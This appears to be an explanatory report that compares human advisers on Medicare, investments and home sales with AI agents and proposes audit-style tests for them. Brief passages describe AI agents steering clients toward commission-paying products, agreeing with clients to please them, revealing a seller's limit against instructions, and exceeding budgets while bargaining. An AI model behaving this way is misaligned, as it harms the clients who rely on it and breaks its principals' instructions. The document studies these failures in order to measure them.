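This is about 16 percent for the doctor's network (184/306 × 23/88) and about 57 percent for the difference between the two forms of Medicare (184/306 × 83/88).

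The calculation assumes that testers with the Medicare-only script got through as often as testers in general, because the published completion rate covers both scripts. The study design had equal numbers of phone attempts for each script. If the 306 attempts did split evenly, the results would be 23/153 and 83/153, or 15 and 54 percent, so the assumption makes little difference.

How the person seeks help matters much more. The table repeats the calculation for phone calls and visits.

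| | Attempts completed | Network: right when reached | Network: right per attempt | Difference: right when reached | Difference: right per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 53% | 23% | 12% | 92% | 49% |
| Face to face | 100% | 35% | 35% | 100% | 100% |
| All | 60% | 26% | 16% | 94% | 57% |

The visits took place at only some of the sites, and only 23 visits used the Medicare-only script, so the perfect scores may be partly luck. Face-to-face conversations also lasted longer. With the Medicare-only script, they averaged 49 minutes, compared with 31 by phone.

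Real clients can call again if they don't get through. If each call had an independent 53 percent chance of reaching a counselor, a client who called up to three times would succeed 90 percent of the time. But an office with too few staff this week will probably have too few next week, so the true figure is likely lower. Delay also matters because members can change plans only at set times. The main annual window runs from October 15 to December 7, according to KFF's *Medicare Open Enrollment and Coverage Options* (2026).

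An AI agent that answers at any hour has a large advantage on this measure. A hypothetical agent that always responds and correctly explains the difference between the two forms of Medicare 70 percent of the time would do better than an attempt to reach a counselor, at 57 percent, and worse than a completed conversation with one, at 94 percent. However, it would give 30 wrong explanations in 100 attempts, while none of the 88 counselors gave a wrong one. Evaluators should therefore report right answers, wrong answers and failures to get an answer separately.

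### Brokers and their commissions

A broker who earns money from each enrollment has a stronger reason to return a call, though no published audit measures how often brokers do. Commissions also give brokers a reason to prefer some plans to others. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, caps these commissions. According to *Contract Year 2027 Agent and Broker Compensation Rates* (Mulcahy, 2026), the 2027 cap in most states is $725 for a new Medicare Advantage member and $363 for each renewal. For a separate drug plan, the cap is $130 for a new member and $65 for each renewal.

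The federal government does not cap Medigap commissions. They are typically about 20 percent of the premium in the first year and 10 percent afterwards, according to MedPAC (2024), the body that advises Congress on Medicare. On the average 2023 premium of $2,604, a broker would earn $521 in the first year and $260 in each later year. A broker who sells a client both a Medigap policy and a drug plan would earn about $651 in the first year, compared with $725 for a Medicare Advantage plan. This comparison mixes 2023 premiums with 2027 caps, and the difference would disappear at a Medigap premium of $2,975, only 14 percent above the 2023 average.

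The incentive to recommend Medicare Advantage looks modest by the official rates. But most brokers in focus groups for the Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation, said that Medicare Advantage paid them more (BenefitsPRO, 2023). Their total pay may also include bonuses that the official rates leave out.

Commissions can differ much more between individual plans. Many big insurers have recently cut some commissions to zero, according to ThinkAdvisor, and CMS now asks insurers to report voluntarily which plans pay no commission. A broker who recommends one of these plans gives up as much as $725. Even an honest broker may not mention every plan. A Commonwealth Fund study found that brokers' online tools displayed on average 43 percent of local Medicare Advantage plans and 65 percent of drug plans, according to RISE Health.

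Brown University's *Study finds payments to Medicare Advantage brokers potentially reached $10 billion annually* (2026) estimates that these payments rose from about $3.9 billion in 2014 to $10 billion in 2022. The researchers assumed that insurers paid the maximum rates and had no data on bonuses, so the true total could be lower or higher. Rosanes's *CMS moves to drop Medicare Advantage broker pay caps for 2028* (2026) reports that in November 2026 CMS proposed to remove the caps on broker pay for 2028 and rely on "market-based guardrails" and new federal oversight. If the proposal takes effect, differences in pay could widen, and measurements of brokers made under the caps may no longer apply.

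Brokers must score at least 85 percent on an annual test of Medicare knowledge, but the test doesn't measure what they recommend. Shen and Kallus (2024) registered an audit of those recommendations in *Intermediaries in the Medicare Market*, planning 650 to 950 calls to brokers at two large call centers and in the country's largest directory of Medicare agents. In the main script, traditional Medicare is the appropriate choice, so a recommendation of Medicare Advantage counts against the broker. Some callers, chosen at random, say they will compare several brokers' recommendations. The researchers also plan to use changes in commissions to estimate how much pay affects advice.

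Callers also ask for a specific type of Medigap policy. Policies of the same type have identical benefits whichever insurer sells them, so the client loses the difference between the recommended premium and the cheapest available. If the broker recommends a policy at $2,700 a year and an identical one costs $2,300, the advice costs the client $400 a year. The researchers also compare the recommendation with the cheapest policy the broker is authorized to sell, which helps to distinguish the effect of a limited range from that of poor or self-interested advice.

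Shen and Kallus have not published results. The registry entry, last updated in March 2026, lists the experiment as incomplete and planned to end in October 2026. In a second experiment, running to July 2027, they ask licensed brokers to advise hypothetical clients. Until the results appear, there is no good estimate of how often Medicare brokers steer clients or change their plans without consent.

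### Choosing alone, with a broker and with an algorithm

Researchers have spent longer studying people who choose health plans without help than studying brokers, and they find that these people often choose poorly. They pay too much attention to premiums and too little to later bills. A plan with a premium $40 a month lower costs $420 more over the year if it leads to $900 more in drug and doctor's bills.

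Brokers do not seem to correct this. *Managing Intelligence* (Gruber, Handel and colleagues, 2020) studied a large private exchange where about 800 agents helped retirees choose Medicare Advantage plans.

The exchange assigned clients to agents at random, so differences between agents' results did not come from differences in their clients. In 2015 the average client ended up in a plan that cost $1,260 a year more than the cheapest suitable option, counting premiums and expected bills. That was 30 percent of total costs, similar to the losses in earlier studies of people choosing drug plans or employers' plans. Choices were also six to seven times as sensitive to premiums as to expected bills.

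The comparison with those earlier studies is rough because they covered different products. Gruber and colleagues knew of no earlier work on the quality of choices in Medicare Advantage, so there is no baseline for how well people choose these plans on their own. The $1,260 also leaves out the value of keeping a particular doctor, which some clients may have knowingly paid for.

By 2017 the exchange had built a tool into the agents' software that predicted each client's costs under each plan and showed the agent a score. The tool was not a language model. Choices improved by $278 on average, and calls became about 20 percent shorter. The weakest agents gained most, and with the tool they gave better recommendations than the best agents had given without it. The agents still added something by considering the breadth of doctors' networks, which the tool's score left out.

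These are strong results for a combination of human and software, with two reservations. Although the exchange assigned clients at random, it did not assign the tool that way, so the $278 figure comes from comparing different years, adjusted for changes in the plans on offer. All four researchers owned stakes in Picwell, the company that made the tool.

Giving such a tool directly to the public has worked less well, mainly because people don't use it. Gruber and colleagues cite a trial by Bundorf and colleagues in which people were reluctant to take algorithmic advice, although those who took it saved money. An evaluator who tests only willing users will therefore overstate how much a tool helps the average person offered it, just as the counselors' accuracy overstates the help callers get.

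Reluctance may be fading. *Almost half of Americans use AI to review health plans* (Casolo, 2026) reports that 48 percent of more than 1,000 Americans surveyed in October 2026 said they had used AI to review health insurance. The survey came from eHealth, an online broker, and covered health insurance in general, not Medicare specifically. It doesn't show whether the AI helped.

### Language models on benefit questions

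The early tests of chatbots on Medicare used models that are now old. Langston, Charness and Boot (2023), in *ChatGPT, What Is a Deductible?*, found that ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard outperformed a large representative sample of members on Medicare knowledge, while the voice assistant Google Assistant did worse than the sample. Charness, Boot and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential of Generative AI to Support Medicare Decision Making*, reported accuracy above 90 percent for ChatGPT and Bard, but this result also describes old models, since Google dropped the Bard name in early 2024. Both studies used the user-alone baseline, and neither included a counselor or broker.

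The closest comparison with human helpers concerns food stamps (the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, or SNAP). Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits 45 multiple-choice questions each. Experts who audit SNAP decisions had checked the answer key. The 31 caseworkers who worked without a chatbot scored 49 percent on average, compared with the 20 to 25 percent expected from guessing. A real chatbot built for such caseworkers scored between 76 and 82 percent on the same sets of questions.

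That gap of about 30 points probably exaggerates the chatbot's advantage in ordinary work. The researchers deliberately chose difficult questions, and caseworkers said only about half resembled their daily work. They also asked caseworkers not to use Google or other tools, which caseworkers would be free to use with a client on the phone. Each question also stated the client's circumstances, so the chatbot did not have to find them out. On the other hand, the experiment took place in mid-2025, and current models are considerably stronger.

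The other 94 caseworkers saw a suggested answer beside each question. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves to control how many were right. The caseworkers often rejected correct suggestions. When 96 to 100 percent of the suggestions were accurate, they scored 76 percent, about 20 points less than if they had copied every one. They also often accepted wrong suggestions, which cut their accuracy by two-thirds on questions they otherwise found easy. The exchange's agents were better at combining their own judgment with software, perhaps because they had information about their clients that the software lacked.

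Choosing a plan is harder to test than answering questions about rules. *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4 and GPT-5 could pick health plans to suit three invented people with different attitudes to risk. The language models did about as well as an older type of AI system, which was slightly better for the person with moderate risk tolerance. The prompts stated how much risk each person would accept, whereas a real adviser has to work that out from a conversation, often with someone who has never thought about it.

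### Reusing the counselors' script

No published study has asked Medicare counselors and current AI models the same questions. Such a study would be fairly easy to run, because Dugan and colleagues published the scripts, testers' questionnaire and scoring rules from their 2025 audit. Researchers would first replace the plans and doctors in the scripts with current ones near each site. They would then have testers ask counselors and AI agents the questions in the same weeks, since plans and directories change.

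The agents should have web access, as counselors do, and should start with only the facts a tester would volunteer. A third group, people nearing 65, would provide the user-alone baseline by answering the same questions on their own, using Medicare's website.

The results would be more useful if graders worked from recordings and transcripts with the adviser's identity removed, instead of relying on testers to classify what they heard. For the network question, someone should also phone the doctor's office to check the directory. An adviser who says "the directory lists her, but call to confirm" would then earn more credit than one who confidently repeats a wrong listing.

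The researchers should count failed attempts for the AI agents as well. An agent is available at any hour, but an insurer's website may block it, and some older people will give up before they get an answer. Testers who know the script and type well would miss those failures, so at least some attempts should come from people of Medicare age using their own phones or computers.

Factual questions don't reveal steering, so the study should also use Shen and Kallus's case in which traditional Medicare is the appropriate choice. Testers would present it to counselors, brokers, a general-purpose AI agent and an agent run by a company that earns commissions on enrollments. If the company's agent recommended Medicare Advantage much more often than the same model did when no commission was involved, the likely cause would be the company's instructions or the range of plans it makes available to the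 agent.

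## Investment advice: measuring conflicts of interest

The audit of Medicare brokers has no published results yet, but researchers have been sending testers to investment advisers for well over a decade. In 2010, 56 percent of American households sought advice from a financial professional, according to *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016). Many advisers charge clients nothing directly and earn their income from commissions on the funds they sell.

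The advice is often about choosing between two types of fund. An index fund holds the investments in a market index, such as the S&P 500, at low cost. An actively managed fund employs people to pick investments, charges more and usually earns less after fees.

Clients can't easily judge an adviser by the returns they earn. Suppose an adviser's recommendations cost a client 2 percentage points a year, while luck typically moves the client's return 7 points above or below the market's. Over N years, the effect of luck on the average return shrinks to 7/√N points. A common standard for ruling out chance is that the loss be twice that size, which would take 49 years of statements. Auditors therefore grade the adviser's recommendations rather than the client's returns.

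### Visits with assigned portfolios

*The Market for Financial Advice* (Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar, 2012) is the best-known audit of this kind. Professional testers made more than 250 visits to advisers in the Boston area and asked how to invest retirement savings held outside their employer's plan. Half the testers were in their thirties and half in their early fifties (Schoar, *Middle Class Economics Forum*, 2015). The researchers assigned each tester a starting portfolio. Some testers wanted to buy whatever had done well recently, some held stock in the company they worked for, and others held diversified, low-fee index funds.

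The starting portfolios matter because they affect which advice is sound for the client and which is profitable for the adviser. The table shows the recommendations expected from different kinds of adviser.

| Client's starting portfolio | Sound advice | Advice that earns the most | Advice that pleases the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funds with high recent returns | Stop chasing returns | Chase returns in high-fee funds | Carry on |
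| Employer's stock | Sell it and diversify | Sell it and buy high-fee funds | Keep it |
| Low-fee index funds | Keep them | Replace them with high-fee funds | Keep them |

An adviser who knew little would make mistakes with all three portfolios, and the mistakes would have no particular connection to the adviser's pay. If advisers wrongly told 40 percent of index-fund holders to sell and 40 percent of employees to keep their employer's stock, ignorance would be a reasonable explanation. If the figures were 60 and 20 percent, advisers would be making more mistakes where the mistakes raised their pay. With only one portfolio, the researchers could not have told these cases apart.

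The Boston advisers' errors tended to favor their own financial interests. They strongly pushed clients towards actively managed funds in 50 percent of sessions and encouraged index funds in only 7.5 percent. They encouraged return-chasing, and when they mentioned fees they usually played them down. They also pushed active funds on clients who already held low-fee, diversified portfolios, which advisers who only wanted to please their clients would not have done.

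Schoar also says that advisers with a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put the client's interests first, gave better advice than ordinary brokers, who at the time only had to recommend "suitable" investments. The fiduciaries were less likely to move clients out of index funds. But nobody assigned advisers their legal status, and those who choose to be fiduciaries may differ from brokers in other ways.

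A later audit compared firms with different sources of revenue. For *Do Women Receive Worse Financial Advice?* (2020), Bhattacharya, Kumar and colleagues sent trained testers in 2018 and 2019 to all 65 local firms in Hong Kong that advise ordinary investors. They classed advice as bad if it recommended only individual risky securities, because a diversified portfolio is better whatever the client's risk tolerance. Testers got bad advice in 38 percent of visits overall, 41 percent at securities firms, which earn most of their revenue from trading commissions, and 25 percent at financial planners, which depend less on those commissions.

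The difference of 16 percentage points is consistent with trading commissions affecting advice, although the two types of firm may also attract different staff. Trading commissions are a less likely explanation for the planners' 25 percent, which partly reflects how planners treated women. They were significantly more likely to give bad advice to female testers, especially those who seemed confident or willing to take risks, while securities firms gave bad advice to men and women at about the same rate. An evaluator who sent only men would have underestimated how often planners give bad advice.

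Bhattacharya and colleagues doubt that ignorance explains the bad advice, since Hong Kong's advisers have to pass a licensing exam. But an adviser can pass an exam on diversification and still believe that a few well-chosen stocks will do better.

### Advisers who follow their own advice

Such beliefs also complicate the Boston audit. An adviser who sincerely thought that skilled managers beat the market would replace a client's index funds with active ones, just as a self-interested adviser would. Varying the starting portfolio does not distinguish these advisers, because the mistaken belief and the commission favor the same recommendation.

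*The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) examines what advisers bought for themselves. The data, as described in a 2018 draft, cover 3,276 advisers and 488,263 clients of two Canadian firms between 1999 and 2013. The advisers earned commissions, could recommend any mutual fund and had no fiduciary duty. If they knew that the funds they sold were poor value, they should have chosen better ones for their own savings, but they did not.

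| | Clients | Advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly fund fee | 2.36% | 2.43% |
| Share of money in index and other passive funds | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Yearly turnover outside retirement accounts | 34% | 52% |
| Past-year performance of funds bought (average percentile) | 60th | 63rd |

After fees, both groups earned about 3 percentage points a year less than market investments of similar risk. On the average client's account of C$55,300, that is roughly C$1,660 a year.

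The researchers followed more than 400 advisers who stopped advising and found that they went on buying funds that were just as expensive for their type. These former advisers had no clients left to persuade, so they were probably not buying expensive funds only to set an example. Their purchases are especially useful evidence because working advisers collect commissions on their own purchases, so an expensive fund costs them less than it costs a client. Advisers would also have earned about 0.75 percentage points more a year by copying their clients' portfolios exactly, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that their own purchases were for show.

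To test whether clients follow their advisers or pick ones who already share their tastes, the researchers looked at clients whose adviser died, retired or left the industry. Before the switch, only about 1 percent of these clients' purchases coincided with those of their future adviser. Afterwards the overlap rose more than fourfold, so the clients were following whoever advised them.

This is strong evidence that many advisers believed what they said, but it doesn't rule out self-interest. *Costly Financial Advice* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2015), an earlier version of the paper, reported that advisers sometimes made trades that served only themselves. The conflict may also lie with the firm, since a firm that profits from expensive funds can hire advisers who already sincerely believe in them. Linnainmaa and colleagues raise this possibility but don't think it explains their results,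 because the two firms did little screening beyond checking licences.

Removing a commission does not correct an adviser's mistaken beliefs. Suppose advisers wrongly recommend an expensive fund in 70 of 100 visits when it pays a commission and in 60 of 100 when it does not. The commission accounts for ten of the bad recommendations, and the other 60 would remain if commissions were banned. Reporting only the difference of ten would make the advisers look much better than they are, while reporting only the 70 might lead people to expect too much from a ban. A test therefore needs to compare the advice with the correct answer, and also to compare advice given with and without the commission.

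In 2015 the White House's Council of Economic Advisers estimated that ending conflicted advice would raise returns on retirement accounts by one percentage point a year. Linnainmaa and colleagues expect a smaller gain, because advisers with mistaken beliefs would go on giving the same advice. Better training might help, but a regulator would first have to define good advice. Disclosure seems to do little about the conflict itself. Germany required advisers to explain at the start of a session how they earn their money, but Schoar says this had no noticeable effect.

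### Conflicted advice compared with no advice

A client may still be better off with a biased adviser than with none. That depends on how the client would have invested alone, which is hard to observe because people who hire advisers, like people who hire tax preparers, differ from those who don't. *Is Conflicted Investment Advice Better than No Advice?* (Chalmers and Reuter, 2020) uses a change in the retirement plan of Oregon's public universities to estimate how clients would have invested without an adviser.

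Until October 2007, new members of the plan could choose a company whose brokers advised them face to face, or a provider that left them to pick from a list of funds. From November 2007, new members could no longer choose the brokers, and the plan added a provider whose default investment was a target-date fund, which mixes stocks and bonds and becomes less risky as retirement approaches.

The brokers' clients tended to be younger, lower paid and less educated than other members, and few worked in economics departments or business schools, so comparing them with economists who chose their own funds would have been misleading. The researchers instead used traits like these to predict which of the later members would have wanted a broker. Among the quarter with the highest predicted demand, 47.5 percent chose a target-date fund, compared with 28.7 percent of the quarter with the lowest. This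 suggests that many people who would have used a broker chose a target-date fund instead.

The brokers' clients earned significantly less than they would have in target-date funds, while bearing similar risk. In a 2018 draft of the paper, Chalmers and Reuter attribute about half of the shortfall to broker fees, which averaged 0.90 percent a year. That implies a total shortfall of around 1.8 percentage points a year.

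Before the change, however, the default at the main provider without brokers was a money market fund, which is nearly as safe as cash and earns little. People who were likely to want a broker and had one then took more stock-market risk than similar people without one, with portfolio betas 0.20 higher. Beta measures how far a portfolio moves with the market, so when the market rose 10 percent, their portfolios would typically gain about 2 percentage points more. Someone who would otherwise have left everything in a money market fund could come out ahead even after paying high fees.

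An invented example shows how much the alternative to a broker's portfolio matters. A client invests $10,000 for 20 years. A target-date fund earns 6 percent a year, the broker's portfolio earns 4.2 percent (1.8 points less), and a money market fund earns 2 percent.

| | Yearly return | Value after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Target-date fund | 6.0% | $32,100 |
| Broker's portfolio | 4.2% | $22,800 |
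| Money market fund | 2.0% | $14,900 |

The same advice leaves a client $7,900 better off if they would otherwise have stayed in the money market fund, and $9,300 worse off if they would otherwise have taken the target-date fund. In the first case, the client also takes on more risk, which these figures don't include.

In the Oregon data, fewer than half of the new members with the highest predicted demand took the target-date fund, so the fund is an imperfect stand-in for what brokers' clients would have done. The researchers also compared members who joined just before and just after the change. The later group got more return for the risk they took, even excluding members with target-date funds. But that comparison covers only 2009, which is very little data.

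An evaluator can use the default fund as the baseline for what happens if nobody acts, and in this plan it outperformed the professional. An AI agent that recommends a low-cost target-date fund would add almost nothing for an employee whose plan already puts them in one, but the same recommendation could be worth a great deal to someone with $50,000 in a current account.

### Disciplinary records

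Public disciplinary records are a possible alternative to audits, which are slow and expensive. American brokers register with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which publishes their customer disputes, regulatory penalties and other disclosures. Egan and colleagues used these records to follow about 1.2 million advisers from 2005 to 2015. They counted six of FINRA's 23 disclosure categories as misconduct, including regulatory penalties and customer disputes that ended in the customer's favor. They left out pending and rejected complaints.

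In an average year, 0.60 percent of advisers acquired a new record of misconduct, and 7.28 percent had at least one from some point in their careers. Among currently registered advisers with a record, 27 percent had two or more. Bad luck would produce far fewer repeats. Advisers stayed in the data for an average of 3.6 years after their first offence, so if misconduct struck at random, the share with another would be

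1 − (1 − 0.006)^3.6 ≈ 2 percent

One offence can produce more than one entry, which would inflate the number of repeats, but probably not from 2 percent to 27.

About half of advisers lose their jobs after misconduct, and 44 percent of those find another job in the industry within a year. Roughly seven in ten offenders are therefore still in the industry a year later. Misconduct rates also differ widely between firms: more than one in seven advisers had a misconduct record at Oppenheimer & Co., compared with about one in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors.

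A client can use the records to avoid repeat offenders. The records also provide some evidence of answerability, since the median settlement was $40,000. But a clean record is weak evidence of good advice. A broker could legally sell a client a suitable but expensive fund, and a client who has never heard of a cheaper one has no reason to complain. Pushing active funds would have added nothing to the records of most of the Boston advisers who did it. Egan and colleagues distinguish misconduct from steering, which other researchers have found among advisers who broke no rules.

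### Giving AI agents the same tests

The Boston audit would need few changes to work on AI agents. The tester's script would become a prompt giving the client's age, savings and current investments, followed by a request for help with retirement. The evaluator would again vary the starting portfolio and could score the reply by the yearly fee:

portfolio fee = sum of (share of money in each fund × that fund's fee)

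If an agent puts 60 percent of the money in an index fund that charges 0.05 percent a year and 40 percent in an active fund that charges 0.90 percent, the client pays 0.39 percent a year, or $390 on $100,000. The index fund alone would cost $50. The evaluator should score diversification separately, for example by the largest share in any one company, because a portfolio of three stocks has no fund fees but is poorly diversified.

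Advice that pleases the client deserves more attention with AI agents than it did with the Boston advisers, because companies train language models partly on what users like. An agent that agrees with everyone would leave a client's index funds alone and so look more loyal than the Boston advisers. But it would also tell an employee to keep all their savings in their employer's stock, which an evaluator who tested only index-fund holders would miss.

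As with Medicare plans, an evaluator can also run the same agent with and without a commission. Only one version's instructions would say which funds pay the company that operates the agent. Combining three starting portfolios, two ages, two genders and the two sets of instructions gives 24 cases. Running each 50 times would take 1,200 conversations, almost five times the number of visits in a 250-visit audit. Comparing the results for men and women would also show whether the agent treats women as Hong Kong's planners did.

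If the agent recommends the funds that pay a commission more often when it is told about the commission, the instructions are causing the steering. If it doesn't, the company may still have a conflict of interest. It could have trained the model on material that favors its own funds, or given the agent a list that leaves out the cheap ones. Reuter and Schoar (2024), in *Demand-side and Supply-side Constraints in the Market for Financial Advice*, warn that algorithms can contain conflicts of interest that neither households nor regulators can see. A company could also choose a model because it already favors expensive funds, just as a firm can hire advisers who sincerely believe in active management. To detect this, the evaluator would have to compare the agent's recommendations with the correct answer and with those of other companies' agents.

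Researchers can't examine an AI agent's own portfolio, as they can a human adviser's, because the agent has no savings to invest. The closest substitute is to give the underlying model the same case as an exam question, outside the company's product. If the model picks the index fund in the exam but the agent recommends the active fund to the client, a lack of knowledge in the model doesn't explain the recommendation. This is weaker evidence than the Canadian data, in which advisers lost their own money by acting on their beliefs.

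The Oregon comparison would be easier to improve on. Chalmers and Reuter had to predict who would have wanted a broker, because American retirement plans are not allowed to withhold advice from members at random. Researchers working outside such plans could recruit volunteers with savings to invest and offer an AI agent to a random half of them. After a few months, they could compare the two halves' fees, diversification and share in stocks, without waiting decades for returns. They should count everyone offered the agent, including those who ignored it. They would also need to recruit a third group with a human adviser now as the professional baseline, since the Boston visits took place before 2013.

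Serious misconduct is too rare for any of these tests to measure. If an adviser has 100 clients and each new record concerns one of them, FINRA's rate of 0.60 percent a year equals 6 cases per 100,000 clients. If each of the 1,200 conversations counts as a year of advice to one client, the expected number of cases is 0.07. Even an agent with ten times that rate of misconduct would have about an even chance of completing the test without a single case, so estimates for AI agents would have to come from records of real use.

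## Home sales and negotiation: does the intermediary try as hard for the client?

The Canadian advisers bought much the same expensive funds for themselves as for their clients. Estate agents (also called brokers in the US) sometimes sell their own homes, so researchers can make the same comparison for them, but the results are different.

A commission gives an estate agent only a weak reason to want a higher price. The usual American commission was 6 percent of the sale price, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Do Real Estate Agents Exploit their Information Advantage?*. The seller's agent and the buyer's agent split it equally, and each passes about half of their 3 percent to their firm. If the price rises by $10,000, the seller gets another $9,400, while the seller's agent earns another $300 and keeps about $150 of it.

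Suppose a seller has an offer of $400,000. Another week on the market would bring a 40 percent chance of an offer of $410,000, and the first buyer is willing to wait. The week would cost the seller $500 in mortgage interest and bills, and the agent $200 in time and advertising. The expected gains from waiting are:

seller: 0.4 × $9,400 − $500 = $3,260

agent: 0.4 × $150 − $200 = −$140

The seller should wait, but the agent does better if the seller accepts today. The agent doesn't have to lie to get the seller to accept. Saying that $400,000 is a good offer may be enough, since the seller probably hired an agent partly to judge offers. The adviser who sold high-fee funds earned more by recommending the wrong product, whereas the agent gains by avoiding extra work that would benefit almost only the client.

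### When the agent owns the home

An estate agent who sells their own home keeps nearly all of any increase in the price. In *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, Levitt and Syverson (2008) used this to measure the effect of agents' weaker incentive when they sell a client's home. They studied about 98,000 home sales in suburban Chicago, including roughly 3,300 in which an agent owned the home. After adjusting for location, condition and other recorded characteristics, they found that agents' own homes sold for 3.7 percent more than clients' homes and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer.

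On a $400,000 home, a 3.7 percent higher price means an extra $14,800. The client would keep about $13,900 of that after commission, and the agent would take home $222. *Do Real Estate Brokers Add Value When Listing Services Are Unbundled?* (Bernheim and Meer, 2008) cites a similar result for condominiums, where agents sold their own units for 3 to 7 percent more than their clients' units.

Lack of skill doesn't explain the gap, because agents get the higher price when they sell their own homes. Clients may be in more of a hurry, which could explain part of it. By these figures, a client gives up about $1,460 for each day saved. Few people would knowingly pay that much to move nine days sooner, but someone who has to start a job in another city might.

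Hidden differences in quality are harder to dismiss. Agents may buy better homes, or maintain them better, in ways that sales records don't show. Levitt and Syverson's best evidence against this is that the gap was wider where agents knew more than their clients. That evidence isn't decisive, because clients know least about their home's value where the neighboring homes are all different, which is also where a few recorded characteristics describe homes worst.

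Even if weaker effort explains the whole 3.7 percent, clients wouldn't necessarily do better by selling their homes themselves. The comparison measures agents against their own best work, and an agent making less than a full effort could still do better than an amateur.

### Owners who sell without an agent

Bernheim and Meer cite figures from the National Association of Realtors, the agents' trade body, showing that the median home sold through an agent fetched 37 percent more than the median home sold by its owner. This gap doesn't measure how much agents raise prices, because the two groups of homes are very different. In early 2004, 44 percent of owner-sold homes never reached the open market, because the buyer and seller already knew each other.

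*The Relative Performance of Real Estate Marketing Platforms* (Hendel, Nevo and Ortalo-Magné, 2009) followed homes and households in Madison, Wisconsin, over seven years. Some owners advertised on a local website, FSBOMadison.com, while others hired an agent, who put the home on the Multiple Listing Service (MLS), a shared database run by local agents. Some homes and households appeared in the data more than once, so the study could adjust for lasting differences between them. It found that prices before commission were no lower on the website, so owners who sold there saved the commission. However, homes on the website took longer to sell and were less likely to sell at all.

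In Madison, hiring an agent also meant getting onto the MLS. If the MLS raised prices and the agent's weak incentive lowered them, the two effects could have cancelled out. Bernheim and Meer separated them by studying about 800 homes on Stanford University land. Only faculty and some senior staff can buy these homes, and the university lists them all for free, so a seller who hires an agent gets advice, marketing and negotiation but no better listing. They had data on 755 sales from 1980 to early 2008, 133 of them through agents.

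The estimated effect of using an agent depends heavily on what the comparison holds constant.

| What the comparison adjusts for | Effect of an agent on the sale price |
|---|---|
| Year of sale | +43% |
| Also size, age, neighborhood and other recorded features | +0.1% |
| Also every lasting feature of the home, recorded or not | −5.9% |
| Also different price trends for different types of home | −7.5% |
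| Also how long the seller had lived there | −7.7% |

The third row uses the 189 homes that sold more than once. For example, two houses might each sell for $500,000 in 1990, both without an agent. Ten years later, one sells for $800,000, again without an agent, while the other sells for $753,000 with one. Any lasting advantage of one house, such as a good view, was already in its 1990 price, so the comparison attributes the 6 percent shortfall to the agent.

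The second and third rows differ by about 6 percentage points, more than the entire gap that Levitt and Syverson found. Hidden quality can therefore matter enough to create a gap of that size, but the Stanford data don't show that it did so in Chicago.

The Stanford estimates are imprecise, with 95 percent intervals of −12 to +1 percent for the third row and −14 to −1 percent for the last row. The data are good evidence that these agents did not raise prices enough to cover their commission, and weaker evidence that the agents lowered prices.

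People who hire agents may be poor negotiators who would have got a low price anyway, and adjusting for the home does not account for this. To check, Bernheim and Meer looked at sellers who had also bought a home on campus. Those who used agents to sell had negotiated about as large a discount when buying as those who did not. Only 17 of the 125 sellers had used an agent, so the check could have missed a moderate difference.

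Agents may have sold homes faster, but the evidence is mixed. The homes they sold went 17.5 percent faster when the comparison adjusted only for the year. When it also adjusted for lasting features of the home, the difference fell to 5.7 percent, which could easily be chance. Sellers also did not all get the same service. One agent's sales fetched about 9 percent more than other agents' sales, in a comparison that adjusted only for recorded features.

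Stanford faculty are unusual clients, and a closed market gives an agent fewer buyers to find. The study is still a useful model for testing AI agents because it separates the effect of the intermediary's work from the effect of the listing. If an evaluator let a human agent advertise on the MLS while the AI agent could use only a free website, a difference in price might have nothing to do with how well either bargained.

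### AI agents that bargain

An AI agent doesn't keep a commission (though the company that runs it might), so it has no financial reason to settle early, but it may do so anyway. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), a study of AI agents that trade consumer goods with each other, found that buyers' agents with large budgets gave in more readily, despite instructions to get the lowest possible price. Some also went over budget or paid more than the retail price.

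*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with people in bargaining over a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000, and neither knew the other's limit. People settled at a median of $230,000, halfway between the two limits. Four small OpenAI models then each played both sides 100 times. Two of them settled at a median of $225,000, which gave the buyer the entire $10,000 between the limits. The other two settled at medians of $226,300 and $228,500.

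The sellers' side did badly partly because several models revealed the seller's limit early, against instructions. Bargaining power also had little effect on the prices the models agreed. When the researchers varied how good each side's alternatives were and how much time it had, GPT-4o-mini settled at a median of $225,000 in all six scenarios that included details of the house, so a seller would typically have gained nothing from having another buyer waiting.

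Shah and colleagues conclude that better models do not negotiate better, but their experiment is poorly suited to showing this. All four models were small and are now old. More importantly, each model played against itself. If a new model bargained harder on both sides, the price might not change. To find out whether a stronger model gets better terms, researchers have to test it against a weaker one.

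### Stronger models and what their users notice

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this with real goods in December 2025. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each got $100 and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell. AI agents then posted the items and haggled over them without consulting anyone. In the version of the market whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods in person. One employee's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned.

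Anthropic ran the market four times. In two of the runs, a random half of the participants had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and the rest had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest. Opus completed about two more deals per person than Haiku. On average, it got $2.68 more when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying, or 13 and 12 percent of the mean price of $20.05. A broken folding bike went from the same seller to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku was selling and $65 when Opus was.

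Anthropic's experiment supports a conclusion about model strength better than Shah and colleagues' work does, because Anthropic assigned the models at random and the two models dealt with each other. *The Automated but Risky Game* also reports that stronger models get better deals. But Anthropic compared its own models, on cheap items, among colleagues who had little reason to exploit one another. The experiment also had no human baseline, so it doesn't show whether the employees would have got more for the bike by haggling themselves.

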